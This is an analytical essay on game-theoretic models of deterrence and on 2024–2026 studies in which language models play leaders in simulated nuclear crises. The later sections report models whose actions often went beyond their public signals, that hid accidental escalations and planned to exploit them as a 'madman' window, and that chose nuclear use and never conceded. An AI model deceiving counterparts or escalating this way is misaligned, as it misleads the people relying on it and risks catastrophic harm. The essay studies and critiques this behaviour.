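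A very good fit can be a warning sign. If every nuclear-armed defender in a small dataset fought, the best-fitting weight on nuclear weapons would be infinite. Crisman-Cox, Gasparyan and Signorino, in *Detecting and Correcting for Separation in Strategic Choice Models*, describe how such "perfect prediction" inflates estimates.

Signorino and Tarar's model also starts after the challenger has made its threat, so it does not remove the selection effect. They too found that alliances were associated with failed deterrence and thought selection might be the reason. Modelling the decision to make a threat would require data on states that considered making one but did not.

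### Bluffs and costs that nobody sees

The attacker in Signorino and Tarar's game moves only once, so it can't bluff. Suppose instead that challengers can bluff, and that 30 out of 100 would fight if the defender resisted. If all 30 make a threat and so do 30 of the other 70, half of the threats are bluffs. The defender should then put the chance that a challenger would fight at 30 percent before a threat and 50 percent after one.

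Lewis and Schultz (2003), in *Revealing Preferences*, built an estimator for a game with this kind of learning. One state challenges, its rival resists or gives in, and a challenger that meets resistance then fights or backs down. The method estimates payoffs from crisis outcomes, even though each state has information about its own payoffs that is hidden from its rival and the researcher. Lewis and Schultz found that outcomes alone are generally not enough to identify the payoffs, so researchers also need to impose restrictions, such as assuming that a variable affects one payoff but not another.

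Their 2003 paper was mainly about the method, and in *Learning about Learning* (2006) they were still applying it to actual data. That paper was a reply to Jonathan Wand (2006), who had shown that some differences they attributed to signalling, and so to how states learn, came from seemingly technical assumptions about the types of states in the game.

Later researchers used structural models to estimate audience costs, which many scholars had thought impossible to measure because leaders who expect high costs avoid actions that would incur them. *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* (Kurizaki and Whang 2015) used data from 1919 to 1939 and found larger costs for democratic leaders, sometimes large enough to make war preferable to a concession. But its model assumed that audience costs change linearly with a country's democracy score, so it could not have found that two equally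 democratic countries had very different costs.

*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) estimates a separate audience cost for each country. In the paper's game, two countries are at peace, in a crisis or at war each month. Each chooses a peaceful, crisis-level or war-level action without seeing the other's choice, and the more hostile action determines the next month's state. A country incurs an audience cost if it de-escalates while its opponent does not. The estimates are based on how often each country starts disputes and how often it backs down.

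They fitted the game to 179 pairs of countries over 180 months, from 1993 to 2007, and filled in the months when nothing happened. About 95 percent of the months were peaceful. They then calculated what would change if one country's audience costs rose:

| Effect of higher audience costs for one country | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| It starts disputes more often | 81% |
| It backs down less often | 78% |
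| Its opponent backs down more often | 75% |
| Its opponent starts disputes less often | 84% |
| Peace becomes more likely in the long run | 65% |

Each pair counts as two cases here, since either country's costs could rise. When both countries' costs rose together, peace became more likely in 80 percent of pairs. A commitment that ties a leader's hands thus seems to make that leader bolder and rivals more careful, and the second effect is usually larger. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco calculated these results from the fitted game; they did not observe what happened when a real country's audience costs changed.

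The study includes only pairs of countries with at least one recorded military incident. This leaves out pairs where deterrence worked so well that neither country ever threatened the other, so some selection bias remains. The study also sets in advance how much governments care about the future, because this can't be estimated from the data. With its monthly discount factor of 0.9, a benefit a year away counts for only 28 percent of the same benefit today, which seems low for a government that values a lasting peace.

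### When several equilibria fit one record

Two pairs of states with identical payoffs may behave quite differently. Zagare and Slantchev illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two states can each yield or stand firm. If both yield, each scores 3. If only one yields, it scores 2 and its rival scores 4. If both stand firm, they fight and each scores 1.

In one equilibrium, A stands firm and B yields; in another, they swap roles. The states never fight in either. In a third, each state randomly stands firm half the time, so they fight in a quarter of crises. A researcher who saw no wars between one pair of states and 25 wars in 100 crises between another might wrongly conclude that the second pair had more to fight about.

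This matters for AI because a new system could change which side each government expects to yield without changing anyone's payoffs. If a government announces that software will control its response, rivals may start to yield only because they expect the government to stand firm. An analyst using a model that ignored this possibility would mistake the change in expectations for a change in the value of war.

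Multiple equilibria also make the fitting itself less reliable. In *Estimating signaling games in international relations* (2019), Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco tested existing techniques on artificial data from the standard crisis-signalling game. The techniques often failed to recover the payoffs used to generate the data, however large the sample, and even when those payoffs allowed only one equilibrium. They failed because the search for the best-fitting payoffs also tries many that allow several equilibria, and for those the game makes no single prediction.

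Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco proposed three methods that did better. They applied these to data on economic sanctions and found that leaders threatened sanctions most often when audience costs were either low or high, a pattern that the older techniques missed. In their study of war and peace, they likewise search for the combination of payoffs and equilibrium that makes each pair's record most likely. They have to assume that each pair stayed in one equilibrium for all 15 years, which would be wrong for a pair whose expectations changed halfway through, perhaps after a new leader took office.

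### Results that hold in many games

Even with the right equilibrium, the estimates could depend on who moves first or whether a state can make a second offer. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, point out that crises, unlike elections, have no natural order of moves. They look for results that hold in every game in which states either agree voluntarily or go to war.

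The main tool is the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any game, there is an equivalent one in which each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie. If no such arrangement could always avoid war, no form of negotiation could.

They find that what states are uncertain about matters a great deal. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 and both know that each has an even chance of winning a war. Whoever wins, each state would lose between 0.05 and 0.30 from the fighting, and only the state itself knows how much. War is then worth at most 0.45 to either, so both would always accept an equal split, even without knowing how much the other would lose.

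Now suppose the cost is known to be 0.05, but each state may be militarily strong or weak, with equal probability, and only it knows which. A strong state beats a weak one 90 percent of the time, and states of the same type have even chances. Before learning its rival's type, a strong state has a 70 percent chance of winning, so war is worth 0.65 to it after the cost, and it will insist on at least that much. If negotiations always ended peacefully, a weak state could get the same by acting as a strong one would. Both states would then have to receive at least 0.65 on average, which adds up to 1.3, more than the whole prize. Some risk of war is therefore unavoidable, whatever the order of moves, unless war costs each state at least 0.20.

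This suggests that secrecy about what an AI system can do, such as how many missile launchers it can find, may be more dangerous than secrecy about how much a government fears war. But the result shows only that the probability of war is above zero, so it could be tiny.

How widely such results apply depends on which games they cover. Slantchev and Tarar objected that Fey and Ramsay's earlier class of models could not represent crisis bargaining, partly because the terms of peace did not depend on how states behaved in the crisis. In the 2011 paper, the terms can depend on that behavior.

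Governments can also create this kind of uncertainty themselves. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can pay to learn its own strength in secret, for example through weapons tests. A rival that bargains hard gives the state a reason to do this, and what the state learns can cause negotiations to break down. Secret trials of a military AI system might have the same effect.

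### What could be measured for AI

Researchers could try to estimate three quantities from the retaliation game: how often an automated system fires by mistake, how likely it is to retaliate, and whether rivals know about it.

| Quantity | Possible data | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Test records, false alarms and accidental firings, with hours of operation | Armed forces may switch a system on mainly in tense periods |
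| Chance of retaliation | Responses to border crossings and close approaches; operating rules | Rivals avoid systems they expect to fire |
| Visibility | Dates of announcements and leaks; rivals' intelligence estimates | Governments choose what to reveal and when |

The error rate is the easiest, because a malfunction is not a strategic choice and researchers can count it without a game.

The chance of retaliation is harder to estimate from how often rivals challenge. With the payoffs of the retaliation game, a challenge is worth 10 + 100e − 110r more to the challenger than holding back, where e is the chance of a mistaken launch and r is the chance of retaliation. This equals −6 when e is 6 percent and r is 20 percent, and also when e is 11.5 percent and r is 25 percent. The challenger behaves identically in both cases, so estimating r from its behaviour requires an estimate of e from accident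 records. Even then, the result would be the challenger's belief about r, which might differ from the real figure.

Researchers could estimate visibility by comparing how rivals behave before and after they learn of a system. Suppose rivals challenge in 60 of 100 disputes when they know nothing about the system, in 50 after a press leak and in 20 after a public demonstration. Challenges then fall by 10 after the leak and by 40 after the demonstration. If rivals who believed the leak reacted as they would to a demonstration and the rest ignored the leak, about a quarter believed it. The comparison would mislead if governments gave demonstrations mainly when they expected a challenge.

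Because nuclear crises are rare, researchers would have to fit such a model to encounters between military aircraft and drones, in which one side decides whether to approach and the other decides how to respond. If armed forces released their records, researchers could use the model to test whether pilots keep further away from automated air defences than from human-operated ones. The results would not show how leaders would treat an automated nuclear system, where the stakes are far higher.

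### Can a model fit anything?

Sceptics object that a researcher can always make a game match the historical record by adding a payoff, a type of state or a move. Fey and Ramsay make the related complaint that their own field resembles "a collection of theoretical anecdotes" because a small change to a game often overturns its conclusion.

The objection holds for a model with as many free payoffs as facts to explain. Suppose a researcher observes only the rows for −1 and 0 in the table of attacks and wars above. Those rows contain four rates, two for attackers and two for defenders. The game also has four unknown payoffs (two for the attacker, measured against doing nothing, and one for each group of defenders), so it could match the rates perfectly even if states did not reason strategically at all.

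The model can still be tested on another group of defenders. If these defenders fight after 76 percent of attacks and their attackers have the same payoffs as before, the model predicts an attack 21 percent of the time. An attack rate of 40 percent in a large sample would be evidence against the model. The researcher could make the model fit by giving this group's attackers a different payoff, but would then need independent evidence that they valued the prize differently.

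A model can also be checked against facts that were not used to fit it. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found that democracies have higher audience costs on average, which they had not assumed. But the correlation between audience costs and a standard democracy score was only 0.18, so this is modest support for the model.

A stricter test would be whether the fitted game predicts later events. The incident data that Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco used run to 2010, three years past the end of their study, so those years could be used for the test. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure, since a forecast of peace every month would have been right about 95 percent of the time in the original data. The model would have to do better than a simple forecast at predicting which pairs of countries start disputes and which country backs down.

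## Language models as leaders in simulated crises

To study what an AI system would do in a leader's place, researchers describe a crisis to a language model, ask it to choose a move and then tell it the consequences. Encounters between aircraft and automated air defences can show how people respond to machines, but not how an AI system would act as a leader.

Two studies from 2024 used models that are now obsolete. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had five models play invented countries. All five showed some escalation, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave human experts and models the same crisis between the United States and China, in which a new automated weapon misfires and causes Chinese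 casualties. The models' answers agreed considerably with the experts' but also differed significantly, and the models could be more aggressive. None of the 2026 simulations below included human players.

### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The two countries were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and one had more nuclear weapons while the other had a larger army. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

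Each turn went as follows:

1. Each model assessed the crisis, its own judgement and its opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It chose a signal, which was a public statement of what it would do.
4. It chose an action, which could differ from the signal.
5. The program revealed both actions at once and updated the score.

The models picked their actions from a menu of 30, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Payne ranked the actions on a scale from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions of them. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

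Separating signals from actions made it possible to measure honesty. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation. At middle levels, which included the first use of nuclear weapons, its actions went further than its signals 70 percent of the time. GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals in about 75 percent of all turns and Gemini's in 50 percent.

Payne argues that credibility can speed up escalation, because two copies of Claude that found each other credible finished their game in only seven turns. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played all 40 turns without escalating beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Each pair played only one game, and credibility can't explain both results.

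### What the nuclear figures count

Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, in 95 percent of games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times random accidents turned lesser nuclear moves by GPT-5.2 into it.

The 95 percent figure may be somewhat high. Payne counts every action ranked 450 or above as tactical use, but two of the six actions in that range are only threats to attack cities. Claude described one of these threats as "staying below actual nuclear use".

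No model chose any of the eight available concessions. The mildest action they took was to return their forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have made it hard for the models to concede, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring provides a simpler explanation, because a concession gave territory to the opponent and territory decided who won. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but no rule subtracted points for dead civilians or rewarded peace.

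Payne also concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. After 268 nuclear-level actions, most of which fell short of nuclear use, opponents de-escalated on the next turn only 25 percent of the time. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), an essay for general readers, applies the 25 percent figure to tactical nuclear use, but the paper itself gives 18 percent for tactical use in one place and 14 percent (4 of 28) in another.

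A low rate of de-escalation after nuclear threats does not show that the threats failed, because the paper does not report the rate after conventional actions. If opponents de-escalated after only 10 percent of conventional actions, nuclear threats were comparatively effective. The measure is also closer to compellence than to deterrence, because it records whether an opponent reversed course but not whether a threat prevented an attack.

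### Deadlines and speed

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The next table leaves out wins and losses from games a model played against a copy of itself.

| | Open-ended: games won | Open-ended: average action | Deadline: games won | Deadline: average action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 78 | 6 of 8 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 187 | 2 of 6 | 198 |
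| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 183 | 3 of 8 | 180 |

GPT-5.2's results are unlikely to be due to chance. If deadlines made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 33 chance that all six of its wins would come in the eight deadline games. Against Claude, it lost all three open-ended games and won all three with deadlines. But the other two models' average actions barely changed, so the tournament provides no evidence that deadlines make language models in general more aggressive.

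The scenarios also differed. The open-ended games were about an alliance under strain and a rising power challenging a declining one. The deadline games were about a winner-takes-all competition for minerals, a military standoff, a fight for regime survival and the fear of a nuclear first strike. The first-strike prompt stated that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that the tournament cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

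The paper mentions early rounds in which GPT-5.2 played the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline and stayed restrained. This suggests that the deadline mattered, but Payne does not report how many such games there were. A clean test would run every scenario with and without a deadline.

Even that would not test speed, meaning how quickly a response follows a warning. The deadline changed what would happen after a turn but left the models no less time to reason during it. On the last turn, a side that is behind will certainly lose if it holds back, and nobody can retaliate if it attacks. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, even a 5 percent chance of winning makes the attack worthwhile. In one such game, GPT-5.2 wrote that there was "no future turn to recover" and used a nuclear weapon.

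Real leaders must deal with what happens after a deadline passes. The result is therefore more relevant to situations like July 1914, when German leaders thought they were running out of time to act, than to an officer with minutes to judge a missile warning. To test the effect of speed, a researcher could keep the scenario and end date fixed and limit how much a model may write before it answers. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) also raises a danger that turn-based games leave out: AI's speed may be a weakness in crises where leaders need to slow things down.

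### Accidents that only one side knew about

At nuclear levels, each action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally going one to three steps further than the model had chosen. The program reported the accident to the model but showed the opponent only the harsher action. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games.

The prompts invited models to consider revealing their accidents, but none did, and some planned to exploit the accidents instead. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably, giving it a "madman" window. Governments sometimes reveal accidents. In March 2022, India publicly admitted that it had accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan two days earlier.

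Staying silent about an accident may have been reasonable in this game, since a model that had escalated on purpose could also have claimed one. Whether an opponent should believe the claim depends on how often the model has deliberately escalated further than it signaled. Suppose accidents affect 10 percent of nuclear-level turns. If the model deliberately exceeds its signals on 60 percent of the other turns, only about one in six of its unexpected escalations is an accident (0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.16). If it does so on 5 percent of the other turns, more than two-thirds are accidents.

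Payne found that opponents treated accidents as deliberate, and compared this to the human habit of blaming other people's actions on their character rather than their circumstances. But assuming intent would usually have been right against Claude, which often went further than it had signaled, though it would have been a serious mistake against a more honest opponent.

The game could also test Acemoglu and Wolitzky's prediction that conflict ends sooner when both sides can see that an error has occurred. The researcher would program the game to inform the opponent of the error after a random half of the accidents, then compare the opponent's next moves with those after the other half.

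### Asking the same question five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, took a simpler approach. They wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about crisis escalation, and had eight models choose one answer from a short list. They gave each model every prompt five times, with the answers in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses. The benchmark is a joint project of CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, which announced it on 3 December in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026).

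In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time and to threaten their use between 8 and 22 percent of the time. Much of the gap between these rates and Payne's 95 percent comes from what each study counts. Payne's figure is a share of games, and an average game had about 31 actions across both sides. If each action had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include nuclear use.

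Payne's results can be converted the other way, into a rate per action. The paper lists 28 actions at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides' last actions in every game were also at that level, the total would be 70 of 658 actions. The rate was therefore between about 4 and 11 percent, and it includes threats to attack cities, which Jensen and colleagues count separately. The two studies may differ little in how often models chose to use nuclear weapons.

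A model that picked at random from Payne's menu would have chosen one of those six actions 20 percent of the time, and at least once in nearly every game. A high share of games with nuclear use is therefore weak evidence of an aggressive disposition. The complete absence of concessions is harder to attribute to the menu, because more than a quarter of the options were concessions.

The models' answers in the benchmark also varied from run to run. All five runs produced the same answer on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne ran most combinations of models and scenario only once or twice, so some of what the paper describes as a model's strategic personality may be random variation.

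On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned the option of a nuclear strike increased the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between countries a bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. They did not collect answers from human experts, so the study does not show whether people would choose nuclear threats more or less often than the models.

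### Off-ramps until one side had a goal

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected nuclear use when they ran their own games, but at first found very little escalation. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had models play Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. The models could write any move they liked and set their own aims. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When Red was given new tactical nuclear weapons, the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

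League and Dawson suggest that escalation in these games comes from the objectives rather than the models' dispositions. They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which is the cause. Their first two versions also differed from Payne's tournament in two ways at once, as the next table shows.

| | Models write their own moves | Models choose from a menu |
|---|---|---|
| No assigned goal | League and Dawson, first two versions: no war | Jensen and colleagues: nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
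| Goal or winning condition | League and Dawson, third version: nuclear use | Payne: nuclear use in 95% of games |

The left-hand column supports League and Dawson, because Red's goal was the main thing that changed before the nuclear use. The right-hand column is less informative because the benchmark consists of single questions, so a small escalation can't grow over several turns.

### Evidence about models or about people

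No humans played the scenarios in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, although the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that models use nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans in the same scenarios. In the cyber wargame, only eight of 97 human teams launched a nuclear attack in the second scenario, but the crisis and the available moves were different, and the teams were not scored.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object to treating such simulations as wargames. They argue that wargames are for studying human judgement under pressure, while games between models yield data about models. Much of a wargame's value, they say, lies in how players reach a decision and what they say about it afterwards. Margo Cohen goes further in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (2026), arguing that even a model that could mirror human decisions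 would not capture how weird people are.

Payne partly agrees. The paper calls its subject "machine psychology", says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and warns that simulation is useful only if researchers calibrate it against human reasoning. But it also presents the games as a test of theories about states, and says the games support and challenge the ideas of Schelling and others.

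That claim is hard to defend without human players. A model may reason like Schelling because crises really follow that logic, or because it learned from Schelling's books. League and Dawson saw an extreme form of this in a set of Napoleonic wargames, where France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. Payne replies that models given the same Cold War setting behaved very differently, so the setting did not dictate their moves. This shows the models differ from one another, but not that any of them resembles a human leader.

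League and Dawson accept that such games are weak evidence of how people would fight, but think machine decisions deserve study in their own right because people and AI may make future decisions together. On that view, a simulation is direct evidence only of the advice a model would give, and other experiments are needed to learn what people do with that advice.

### Separating training data, objectives and menus

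Panda and Reddie attribute the models' escalation to the texts they were trained on. Writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less about ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also sound more willing to use nuclear weapons in public than in private, and models learn mainly from public statements. The best evidence for an effect of training comes from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), which found that switching the language of reasoning from English to Japanese made some models much less likely to recommend a nuclear strike. The objective and the options stayed the same, so the difference presumably comes from training, though the cause could be either the texts or later safety training that works unevenly across languages.

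Payne points to that later training, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to earn better ratings. GPT-5.2 may have learned restraint this way, and a deadline may then have overridden it. Payne notes that outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI has not published the details.

League and Dawson propose an experiment that uses one version of one model and a single scenario. The games would vary in whether the model is assigned goals and whether it chooses moves from a menu or writes its own. This would fill the four cells of the table above under otherwise equal conditions. It could not test the effect of training data, because every game would use the same model.

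Adding the model's training as a third factor would solve this. Researchers could make two copies of a model that anyone may download and retrain, then train one further on writing about deterrence and coercion and the other on the same amount of writing about compromise and war termination. Combining the two copies with two kinds of objective and two ways of moving would give eight versions of the game.

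| Suspected cause | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The copy trained on coercion uses nuclear weapons more often | Both copies use them equally often |
| Objectives | Nuclear use rises when a side has to win | Equal use with and without a goal |
| Menu | Nuclear use rises when models choose from a list, even without a goal | Equal or lower use with a list |

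Playing each version 25 times, or 200 games in all, would give about an 80 percent chance of detecting a cause that changes the share of games with nuclear use by 20 percentage points. The effect of one cause may also depend on another. For example, an order to win might lead to nuclear use only in a model that has learned to treat nuclear weapons as a bargaining tool. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take about 800 games.

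If moves are free-form, coders who don't know which version they are reading would have to rate every move on one scale, and someone has to decide what each move achieves. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that a language model acting as referee can itself cause escalation, because whatever it says happened becomes fact in the game. All eight versions should therefore use the same human referees or fixed rules.

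Equal results from the two copies would be weak evidence against Panda and Reddie, because the extra texts would be a tiny fraction of the model's training data. Jensen and colleagues have already provided a hint about the effect of menus. When they reran some prompts with "None of the above" as an extra answer, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. Across all topics, models proposed 40 alternatives, most of which combined listed options or attached conditions to them. Twelve of the 40 clearly departed from the model's usual answer, of which eight were milder or more cooperative and four were more forceful. At least in single questions, a menu seems to exclude conditional offers more than it pushes models towards force.

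### Newer models

The benchmark's models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were no longer new when it came out. *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) had already tested 15 models that June, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. They played 54 matches of a strategy game on a small grid, in which each side could mine uranium, build a missile silo and message the other side. A nuclear launch decided 85 percent of the matches, and only one match ended in an agreed peace.

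Ricci attributes the launches largely to the rules. A win scores 3 points, a loss or mutual destruction scores 0, and a country that gets hit cannot fire back afterwards. If the opponent launches this turn, a player scores 0 whether or not it launches too. If the opponent doesn't, launching wins at once, while waiting can do no better and risks losing later. Any competent player would therefore launch as soon as it could, so these results cannot show whether newer models are more or less cautious than those in Payne's tournament.

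### Human teams with AI advisers

In current military practice, people make the decisions and AI supplies some of the analysis. Panda and Reddie think language models are most useful in a similar role in wargames, such as writing scenarios, suggesting how an adversary might respond or sorting through notes after a game. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes games in which intelligence officers use AI assistants in simulations of their future work, so that they can try out the tools and report what works best. To find out whether the tools make decisions more escalatory, researchers would need a comparison group that works through the same crisis without them.

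A model's tendencies affect a team it advises only as far as the team follows its advice. Suppose a team would choose a nuclear threat in 10 percent of crises if left alone, and adopts the model's recommendation 30 percent of the time. If the model recommends a nuclear threat in 22 percent of crises, the team's rate rises to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 22 = 13.6 percent, and if it recommends one in 8 percent, the rate falls to 9.4 percent. Switching between these models therefore changes the team's rate by about four percentage points, compared with 14 if the team always followed the advice.

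This assumes that people follow all advice equally often. They may be quicker to accept a recommendation they already favour, and if the model's answers vary, a team can keep asking until it gets the reply it wants. An experiment could randomly assign teams to have no AI adviser, an adviser that answers once, or an adviser that shows how its answers varied over 20 runs. If teams with the single answer escalated more than teams that saw the variation, much of the danger would come from how software presents advice, which is easier to change than a model's training.
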